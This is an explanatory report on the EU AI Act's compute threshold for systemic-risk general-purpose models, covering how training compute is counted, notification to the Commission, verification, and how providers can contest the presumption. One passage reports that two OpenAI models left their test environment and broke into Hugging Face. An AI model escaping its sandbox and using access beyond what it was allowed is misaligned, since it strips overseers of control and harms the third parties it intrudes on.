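# Contesting and extending the EU AI Act's compute presumption of systemic risk

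## How the AI Act classifies the most capable models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the law deals with particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk for these uses, with banned practices such as social scoring at the top. Chapter V instead covers the large models that companies build into many products. Its duties fall on the model's developer, whatever customers later do with the model, and developers of the most capable models have extra duties.

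The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. A chip performing 10^15 of these steps per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, and 10,000 such chips working together would need just under twelve days.

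A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also extend the resulting duties to a model below the compute threshold. Both procedures depend on a few definitions and on how Article 51 of the Act connects them.

### The definitions

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

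The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the trained network inside it is the model. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A provider that offers a model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in France, China or the United States.

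Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities are at least equal to those on record for the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer releases a model better than the existing ones. A model that was among the most advanced at its release can fall well short of the threshold two years later without having changed.

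On a strict reading, only the leading model and its equals would match "the most advanced" models, and a close second would not. The plural "models" suggests a group, but the legislators did not say how large it is, which capabilities to compare, or whose records count.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products other companies build on it. The impact must result from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some examples. A model might make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, people might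 have trouble controlling a model that acts autonomously, or a model might produce disinformation or harmful discrimination on a large scale.

In the same document, the European Commission says that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or their scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks). This is slightly at odds with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that lacks them should not pose it. Article 51 avoids this problem by letting the Commission treat an equivalent impact as sufficient.

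### Article 51 as a decision tree

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* contains two conditions, and a model with systemic risk needs to meet only one of them. Condition (a) is that the model has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Condition (b) is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The compute figure comes afterwards, in Article 51(2), as a way of meeting condition (a). Put as a series of questions, the classification runs like this:

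1. Is it a general-purpose AI model? If not, Article 51 does not apply.
2. Did its training take more than 10^25 FLOP? If so, the law presumes high-impact capabilities, and the model counts as one with systemic risk unless the Commission accepts the provider's argument that it is an exception.
3. If training took less compute than that, do technical tools show high-impact capabilities anyway? If so, the model meets condition (a) directly.
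4. If they do not, has the Commission decided that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act? If so, the model meets condition (b).

A model that gets through all four questions without being caught remains an ordinary general-purpose model, with lighter duties.

Compute is therefore evidence of capability rather than the legal test itself. This matters most for models just under the threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but nothing in Article 51 makes a smaller figure evidence that a model lacks them. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption, but condition (a) still applies if it matches the best models in testing.

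A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider successfully contests the presumption. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* allows the provider to argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk.

The two conditions also take effect differently. Condition (b) requires a decision by the Commission, whereas under condition (a) a model with high-impact capabilities falls into the class by operation of law, and its provider must notify the Commission. This is difficult for a provider whose only guide is question 3, since Article 51 names no benchmark or passing score. Question 2 is much easier to answer, which largely explains why a figure that the legislators introduced as evidence so often looks like the rule itself.

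The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged.

### Why the legislators chose compute

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons. Recitals create no duties of their own, but officials and courts use them to interpret the articles. Two of the AI Act's recitals explain the choice of compute.

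The first reason is that legislators thought compute tracked capability. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's text, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The legislators limited this claim to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They also wanted the count to cover everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, though how to add up these amounts is a separate problem.

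The second reason is that developers can know how much compute a model will use before they can fully test its capabilities. The legislators accepted in recital 111 that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market. Large training runs, however, take considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing resources at the start. Providers can therefore know whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it, as the legislators state in *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

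Early notice gives the regulator time to prepare, which the legislators thought especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source. Once a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, anyone can copy them, and the provider will find it harder to put safety measures in place.

The figure of 10^25 came out of the final negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Those talks ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The recitals give no calculation for the figure. Recital 111 calls it only an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators.

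The legislators had good reason to expect to adjust the threshold. High-impact capabilities are relative to the best models of the day, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. If developers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, a model can match the frontier and still stay under the threshold. A model just over the threshold may also be nowhere near the frontier if the leading developers train with far more compute than before, but the presumption will still apply to it. In its question-and-answer page, the European Commission describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, and mentions that it could change the value or introduce additional thresholds.

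Recital 111 also calls for any threshold or benchmark to be a strong predictor of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. There is a reasonable case that training compute predicts capability. The case that it predicts risk is weaker, because risk also depends on how a provider releases a model and how many people use it. The legislators allowed thresholds to take both factors into account, but the present threshold does not.

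### What classification costs a provider

Even an ordinary general-purpose model comes with duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, its provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

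Open-source providers are exempt from the first two of these if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk lose this exemption, so their open-source providers must meet the ordinary documentation duties as well as the new ones.

The new obligations are in Article 55. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a reproduction of the legal text, the provider must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. As part of this evaluation, it must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and document the results. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from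 August 2* (2026) lists the main areas of concern as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

The provider must track serious incidents and report them to the regulator without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The remaining duty, according to the summary chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

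Article 51 allows a model to be classified on the basis of an evaluation, and Article 55 requires providers of classified models to evaluate them. The compute presumption keeps this from becoming circular, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can be classified without an evaluation. Its provider must then evaluate it thoroughly.

### Who applies the rules, and since when

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(47), any mention of the Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission, so the same institution receives a provider's notification, judges the provider's arguments and can designate further models. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it a qualified alert about a model that may pose systemic risks, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model and can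 act without an alert.

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which contains the fines for providers of general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and a company can be fined solely for refusing an information request. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

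The AI Office's capacity to use these powers is less certain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added a requirement that the Office receive adequate resources, though subject to the normal budget procedure.

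The Office also depends on what companies tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

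## Counting training compute and notifying the Commission

Providers also estimate the compute figure that triggers the presumption. They calculate it from quantities they can observe, such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. Before a run starts, they have to forecast those quantities.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute. The Guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. The study goes into more detail than the Guidelines and sometimes reaches different conclusions, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

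### Two ways to estimate training compute

To use the hardware-based method, a provider multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

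A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed, so the provider needs the peak speed for the format it used. Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so using fewer bits saves time but does not lower the compute total.

The architecture-based method requires no information about chips. For large, dense language models, the Commission gives this approximation:

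training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. Counting all the parameters would make the estimate of training compute many times too high.

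The formula gives these results for three well-known models from 2024:

| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

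Erben and colleagues compared this simple estimate with a more detailed one for Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. Including that computation raised the estimate to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The hardware-based method gives a plausible result too. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

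### How accurate the estimate has to be

The Commission accepts any method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because even 30% less would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. It could matter for Qwen2.5-72B, because adding 30% to 7.8 × 10^24 gives 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Under the Guidelines, however, the provider compares the estimate itself, not the top of its range, with the threshold. A provider that estimated 7.8 × 10^24 would not need to notify the Commission, but it would have to keep monitoring the total.

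The choice of method can matter even more. Erben and colleagues found that in 23 cases where both methods were possible, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore recommend that providers report both figures and that the regulator compare their geometric mean with the threshold. The Commission instead lets providers choose one method, so a provider whose two estimates fall on either side of 10^25 can report the lower one as long as it honestly considers that figure accurate.

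### What counts towards the total

The figures in the table cover only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters.

Post-training therefore counts, including fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the better ones. Post-training used to be a small part of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the budget. Post-training on that scale could push a model from just under the threshold to over it.

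In reinforcement learning, generating the answers can take far more compute than learning from them. The JRC study gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but Erben and colleagues would count the same kind of compute for a model that is, because the games depended on the network's state at the time and were of little use for training anything else.

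They would, however, leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which text in a dataset came from a model, or from which one. The Commission counts this compute, since the legislators named synthetic data generation in recital 111, but it makes an exception for publicly accessible data. It also counts discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Read literally, the exception would let the provider remove this compute from its total by publishing the data.

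According to the Guidelines, providers need not count compute for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- experiments that help only through the lessons researchers draw from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
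- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

The exemption for distillation is important because a developer can use a lot of compute to train a large parent model, then pass on much of its ability to a smaller model whose total excludes that compute. Erben and colleagues also exclude the parent's training compute, but they would count the compute used to run the parent while the smaller model learns from it.

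Developers can also build a model by combining the parameters of existing ones. Under the Guidelines, the training compute of all the combined parameters counts. Erben and colleagues mostly agree when developers merge models into a single set of parameters, though they would count any shared starting model only once. When a developer uses existing models as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component. If a developer combined ten models this way, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under theirs. They acknowledge that developers could exploit their rule to hide compute.

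### Compute spent when people use the model

The largest omission is the compute used to run a model after release. Recital 111 limits the count to activities before deployment, which excludes this compute even though it is not on the Commission's list of exclusions. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates a long chain of reasoning or tries several answers and picks the best. This uses more compute each time someone uses the model but adds nothing to its training compute.

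Erben and colleagues accept leaving out the compute used to generate answers because the companies that deploy a model decide how much to use, while the threshold applies to the model's developer. They also acknowledge that a smaller model might reach advanced capabilities with enough of this compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently in use.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, and it tells providers to monitor their compute throughout. A model could therefore cross the threshold months after its release if the provider keeps training it.

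### When another company modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune models that they did not develop, and the Commission does not want each of them to take on a provider's duties. Under the indicative test in the Guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to use far less.

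The limit is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the compute threshold.

If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the limit is a third of a fixed figure. For an original model with systemic risk, that figure is the compute threshold, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other model, the figure is 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally regards a model that generates language, images or video as a general-purpose model, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would therefore need just over a quarter as much compute to reach the limit if it did not know the model's training compute.

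A company that becomes a provider in this way needs to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

A company can push a model's cumulative training compute past the 10^25 FLOP threshold without using enough compute to become the provider under the one-third test. A third of Qwen2.5-72B's estimated compute is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model is only 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. A company that added 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold without meeting the test. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the company is the provider.

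### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) requires providers to notify the Commission without delay, and the two-week deadline is only the outer limit. The Commission interprets this as a duty that can arise before training begins, so the Guidelines set out the following steps:

1. Before the large pre-training run, the provider estimates the cumulative compute for the whole model, including later stages.
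2. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If it does not, the provider monitors actual and expected compute during training and afterwards, and notifies the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is going to.

The notification must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Two significant figures suggest more precision than the estimate has, since with a 30% margin of error the actual compute could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The provider may submit arguments against the presumption with its notification.

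It is harder to say when a provider "knows" it will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe how uncertainty shrinks as a project advances. Three to twelve months before training, a developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the chips available. Two to six weeks before, it runs small experiments to predict how the full model will behave. Shortly before the start, it settles the configuration and commits the chips.

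They recommend notification at this last point, when the estimate is fairly reliable but the developer has not yet spent most of the compute. Their timeline puts this point between a few days and two weeks before training, but their summary gives three to four weeks. They also say that much of this rests on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees.

A developer that trains its model continuously may never have such a moment. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify the Commission once it commits to a training plan that will cross the threshold within a set period. They also suggest that providers send more detailed information after training and again when the model is final.

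If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, even if the Commission designates it later, so failing to notify does not delay them.

### Checking what providers report

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is a good basis for regulation partly because outsiders can verify it. The later JRC study, which Heim co-wrote, shows how difficult verification is in practice. A provider might underreport the compute used in a training run or not declare the run at all.

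The easiest check on a reported figure is to estimate it in more than one way. The AI Office could ask for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and derive a third from the energy used in training. The Act already requires providers to document their training compute and energy consumption, and the Commission can request this information.

This check is good at catching gross errors but weak near the threshold. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24, avoid the presumption and stay within that normal variation. The provider also supplies the inputs, so a consistent set of false figures would pass.

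Cloud companies could supply independent evidence. They record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. But a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or are closely tied to the company that owns them. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to the study, so the EU would also need other countries' help or have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud company for records to support their figures.

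To find undeclared training runs, a regulator first needs to know who could carry one out. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The regulator could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. The task is more manageable because relatively few companies have enough chips to cross the threshold. However, the map would not show what owners use their clusters for.

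Employees may know more, and EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for such reports. Chips that log their own activity could provide stronger evidence, but the necessary technology does not exist yet and would require cooperation among governments and chipmakers worldwide.

The AI Office can also use measurements of a model's capability to check its training compute, even though the compute figure was supposed to stand in for such measurements. More pre-training compute generally leads to better benchmark scores, so unusually high scores can indicate unreported compute. This check works for both declared and undeclared runs and requires no confidential information. But a model trained on better data or with more efficient methods would also score above what its compute predicts, so Erben and colleagues propose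 using the results to decide which models to investigate further.

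## How a provider can contest the presumption

A provider that notifies the Commission can argue in the same notification that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Article 52(2) of the AI Act gives providers this right, and Article 52(3) covers the rejection of their arguments. Most of the detail is in paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's Guidelines, as numbered in the text it approved in July 2025. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, the Commission adopted the Guidelines in November 2025.

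A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is wrong in its case. Alternatively, it can argue that the model has these capabilities but still presents no systemic risk.

### From filing to decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider submits its arguments with the notification. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an online guide, it must use EU SEND, a platform for sending confidential documents.
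2. The Commission assesses the arguments.
3. If the Commission intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft of the decision. The provider can respond and can consult the Commission's file on the case.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons either way.

The provider bears the burden of proof, so a challenge fails if the evidence is inconclusive. Article 52(3) requires the European Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated that the model is free of systemic risk.

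Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives providers the rights to respond and to see the file, but the Commission can withhold confidential material and business secrets. This could handicap a provider, because the capability argument depends on how its model compares with competitors' models, and the Commission may hold unpublished information about those.

The provider's arguments are due by the same two-week deadline as the notification, usually before there is a model to test. The Commission therefore considers arguments about what a model will be able to do as well as what it can already do. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

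Article 52 also offers no obvious second attempt at contesting the presumption. A provider whose model the Commission designated on the basis of Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but a provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption has no equivalent right. Article 52(2) mentions only arguments that accompany the notification, which matters if newer models later overtake the provider's. The provider could then ask the Commission to reconsider, but Article 52 would not oblige the Commission to do so. A provider could also ask the EU courts to annul a rejection, as companies can with other Commission decisions addressed to them.

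### The capability argument

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. The European Commission considers this argument appropriate when a provider had to notify it because of the presumption but thinks the presumption is unfounded for its model.

The provider should submit whatever it knows at the time about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If it has no results yet, it can submit forecasts. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to add other information that bears on capability. The left-hand column below lists the kinds of information named in the Guidelines, and the right-hand column gives their relevance, which the Guidelines do not explain.

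| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | They show how closely the model resembles others whose scores are already public. |
| Number of training examples | Together with the parameters, it allows a check on the compute estimate. |
| Data curation and processing | Better data can raise scores without extra compute. |
| Training techniques | Reinforcement learning can add abilities that a model lacks after pre-training. |
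| Input and output modalities | A model that writes text and code can do more kinds of task than one that only makes images. |
| Expected tool use | With a web browser or a way to run code, a model can complete tasks that it would otherwise fail. |
| Expected context length | The amount of text a model can handle at once limits the length of the tasks it can do. |

These facts help the Commission judge whether a model's low scores are believable and whether the scores will stay low once people use the model with tools. None of the facts could show on its own that a model is weak.

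The Commission then asks whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase that also appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. Calling the presumption into question takes less than disproving it, but "manifestly" means the doubt has to be plain. Article 52(2) requires arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds closer to proof. The Guidelines cannot lower a standard in the Act, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider whose model is slightly behind the best models would probably fail under either wording.

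The provider's model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A provider that notifies before a long training run therefore cannot rely on the argument that competitors will probably have better models by the time it releases its own. Scores that are too high to rebut the presumption one year might be low enough the next.

In this assessment, the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider that used ten times the threshold will find it harder to rebut the presumption than one that used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. This makes sense if compute is evidence of capability, since more compute is then stronger evidence. But compute counts twice, first in triggering the presumption and again in deciding whether the provider has rebutted it. A developer that wasted much of its compute on an inefficient run therefore has a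 harder case to make than an efficient competitor with an equally capable model.

The Guidelines do not specify which benchmarks to use, how far below the best models a score must be, or which reference model's score would be the cutoff. One of the JRC studies proposes a capability score that could fill this gap. For now, a provider has to choose its own comparison and persuade the Commission that it is fair.

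### Forecasting scores from smaller training runs

The Commission mentions scaling analyses as a possible basis for forecasts but does not explain how to carry one out. The method relies on a regularity in how language models learn. As developers increase training compute, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, called the loss, tends to fall along a smooth curve. A developer can use this to make a forecast as follows:

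1. It trains several small models with the same design and similar data, using more compute for each one.
2. It measures the loss of each model and fits a curve to the results.
3. It extends the curve to the compute planned for the full model.
4. It converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score, using models for which it knows both figures.

A common form of the curve is:

loss = E + k × C^(−a)

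Here C is training compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since text is never completely predictable. The developer chooses E and the constants k and a so that the curve fits the small runs.

Converting the forecast loss into a benchmark score is usually less reliable than forecasting the loss. A simplified example, which extrapolates scores directly from compute without using the loss, shows how a small error can grow. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^22 FLOP and another with 10^23, and they answer 10% and 18% of a benchmark's questions correctly. The ratio of right to wrong answers has nearly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.22. If the ratio grows by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP will reach a ratio of 0.90, or a score of 47%.

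The larger of the two test models might instead have scored 22%, perhaps because the benchmark has few questions and the model guessed a few more correctly. The ratio would then grow about 2.5 times with each tenfold increase in compute, and the forecast would be 66%. A four-point difference in a small run would therefore change the forecast by 19 points. Developers reduce this problem by training more small models and using larger benchmarks, but the full model may still need a hundred times as much compute as the largest test run.

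Some abilities barely show in small models. Many useful tasks require getting a series of steps all right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step task in about one in 1,000 attempts, while one that does so 90% of the time will complete it in about 35% of attempts. If every small model scores close to zero, the developer has no trend to extend, and a forecast of continued failure could be badly wrong.

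Later stages of development can also make a forecast too low. Small runs often cover only pre-training, but reinforcement learning and access to tools may add a lot to the finished model's scores. A forecast can be too high if, for example, the developer runs short of good data for the full run or training becomes unstable.

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption benefits from a low forecast of its model's capabilities. The provider also chooses the small runs, the benchmarks and the shape of the curve used to make the forecast, and a series of defensible choices could produce a misleading result. The Commission can evaluate a finished model itself, but before training it has only the provider's forecast and the information behind it.

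### Why safeguards do not support the risk argument

The European Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may occasionally present no systemic risk, but the Guidelines give no example. The Commission's *General FAQ* says only that a model might not present systemic risks "for other reasons" than a lack of capability.

Under the Guidelines, a provider cannot contest the presumption by relying on mitigations, whether already in place or only planned, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. In the Commission's view, even with these mitigations the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can, however, use the mitigations to help meet its duties under Article 55.

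This rule makes sense because, if safeguards could take a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have to test them, keep them up to date or report serious incidents when they failed. Users also find ways around safeguards, and anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards by further training.

Mitigations can be hard to distinguish from characteristics of the model. For example, a developer might remove texts about dangerous viruses from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. The developer could call this a mitigation, which would not help its case, or one of the "specific characteristics" to which Article 52(2) refers. The Commission lists data curation as relevant to capability, so the developer would do better to present the missing knowledge as a limit on what the model can do. However, a gap in one subject would not necessarily take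 an otherwise leading model out of the most advanced group.

The argument that a model will have few users is also weak. Under the definition of systemic risk, a significant impact can come from either a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm, and a model with few users could still help one of them develop a weapon. The number of users could also grow, because the provider can change how it sells the model at any time.

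### Whether capability and systemic risk are separate conditions

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and does not mention the risk itself as a further condition. Yet Article 52(2) lets a provider avoid the classification by showing that a model with these capabilities presents no systemic risk.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. On this reading, high-impact capabilities alone are not enough, because any of the most advanced models would then belong to the class even if it could not cause systemic harm.

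Recital 112 gives this reading some support. As reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it provides that a model that meets the threshold for high-impact capabilities "should be presumed" to be one with systemic risk. A presumption would be unnecessary if having the capabilities were enough to establish systemic risk.

The European Commission reads Article 51 more literally than Hacker and colleagues do. Under its Guidelines, a model belongs to the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. The absence of systemic risk is an exception that the provider must prove, and the provider has to comply until the Commission accepts its arguments. On the reading of Hacker and colleagues, a capable model without systemic risk would not belong to the class, so its provider could argue that the duties had never applied.

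Hacker and colleagues give a model with near-perfect guardrails as their example of a capable model without systemic risk. This example conflicts directly with the Commission's rule on mitigations, but their broader interpretation does not depend on the example, since a model might lack systemic risk for some other reason.

They also discuss what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and the answer determines what a provider has to show. They consider three possibilities:

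- **New kinds of risk.** Only risks that older models do not pose at all would count. Since older models can already help with cyberattacks or disinformation to some extent, this would exclude much of what the legislators had in mind.
- **Higher levels of risk.** A risk would count if the most advanced models made it significantly more likely or more severe than less advanced ones do.
- **Risks from shared abilities.** A risk would count if it came from any ability that the most advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination and false information could then qualify.

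Hacker and colleagues would like a broader definition but conclude that the higher-level reading fits the Act best. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities, and Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, a provider could make the risk argument by comparing its model with older ones. If the model gave an attacker no more help with a biological weapon than existing models do, that risk would not be specific to its capabilities, however serious it was in absolute terms. The provider would need to make the same comparison for every other systemic risk, and such evidence is hard to produce.

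One criticism of the Act is that it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. An older model can drop out of that group even though it is as risky as before and people still use it in the same ways. When progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it also becomes unclear which are the most advanced. A provider arguing that its model is not among the most advanced could benefit from either situation without making the model any safer.

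### Testing for capability and risk together

Regulators could try to measure both conditions. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the JRC's external studies, proposes a "dual trigger". Ordinary benchmarks would measure a model's general capabilities, and safety benchmarks would measure its tendency to cause particular kinds of harm. Vanschoren proposes using both because a very capable model is not necessarily dangerous and a less capable one may be.

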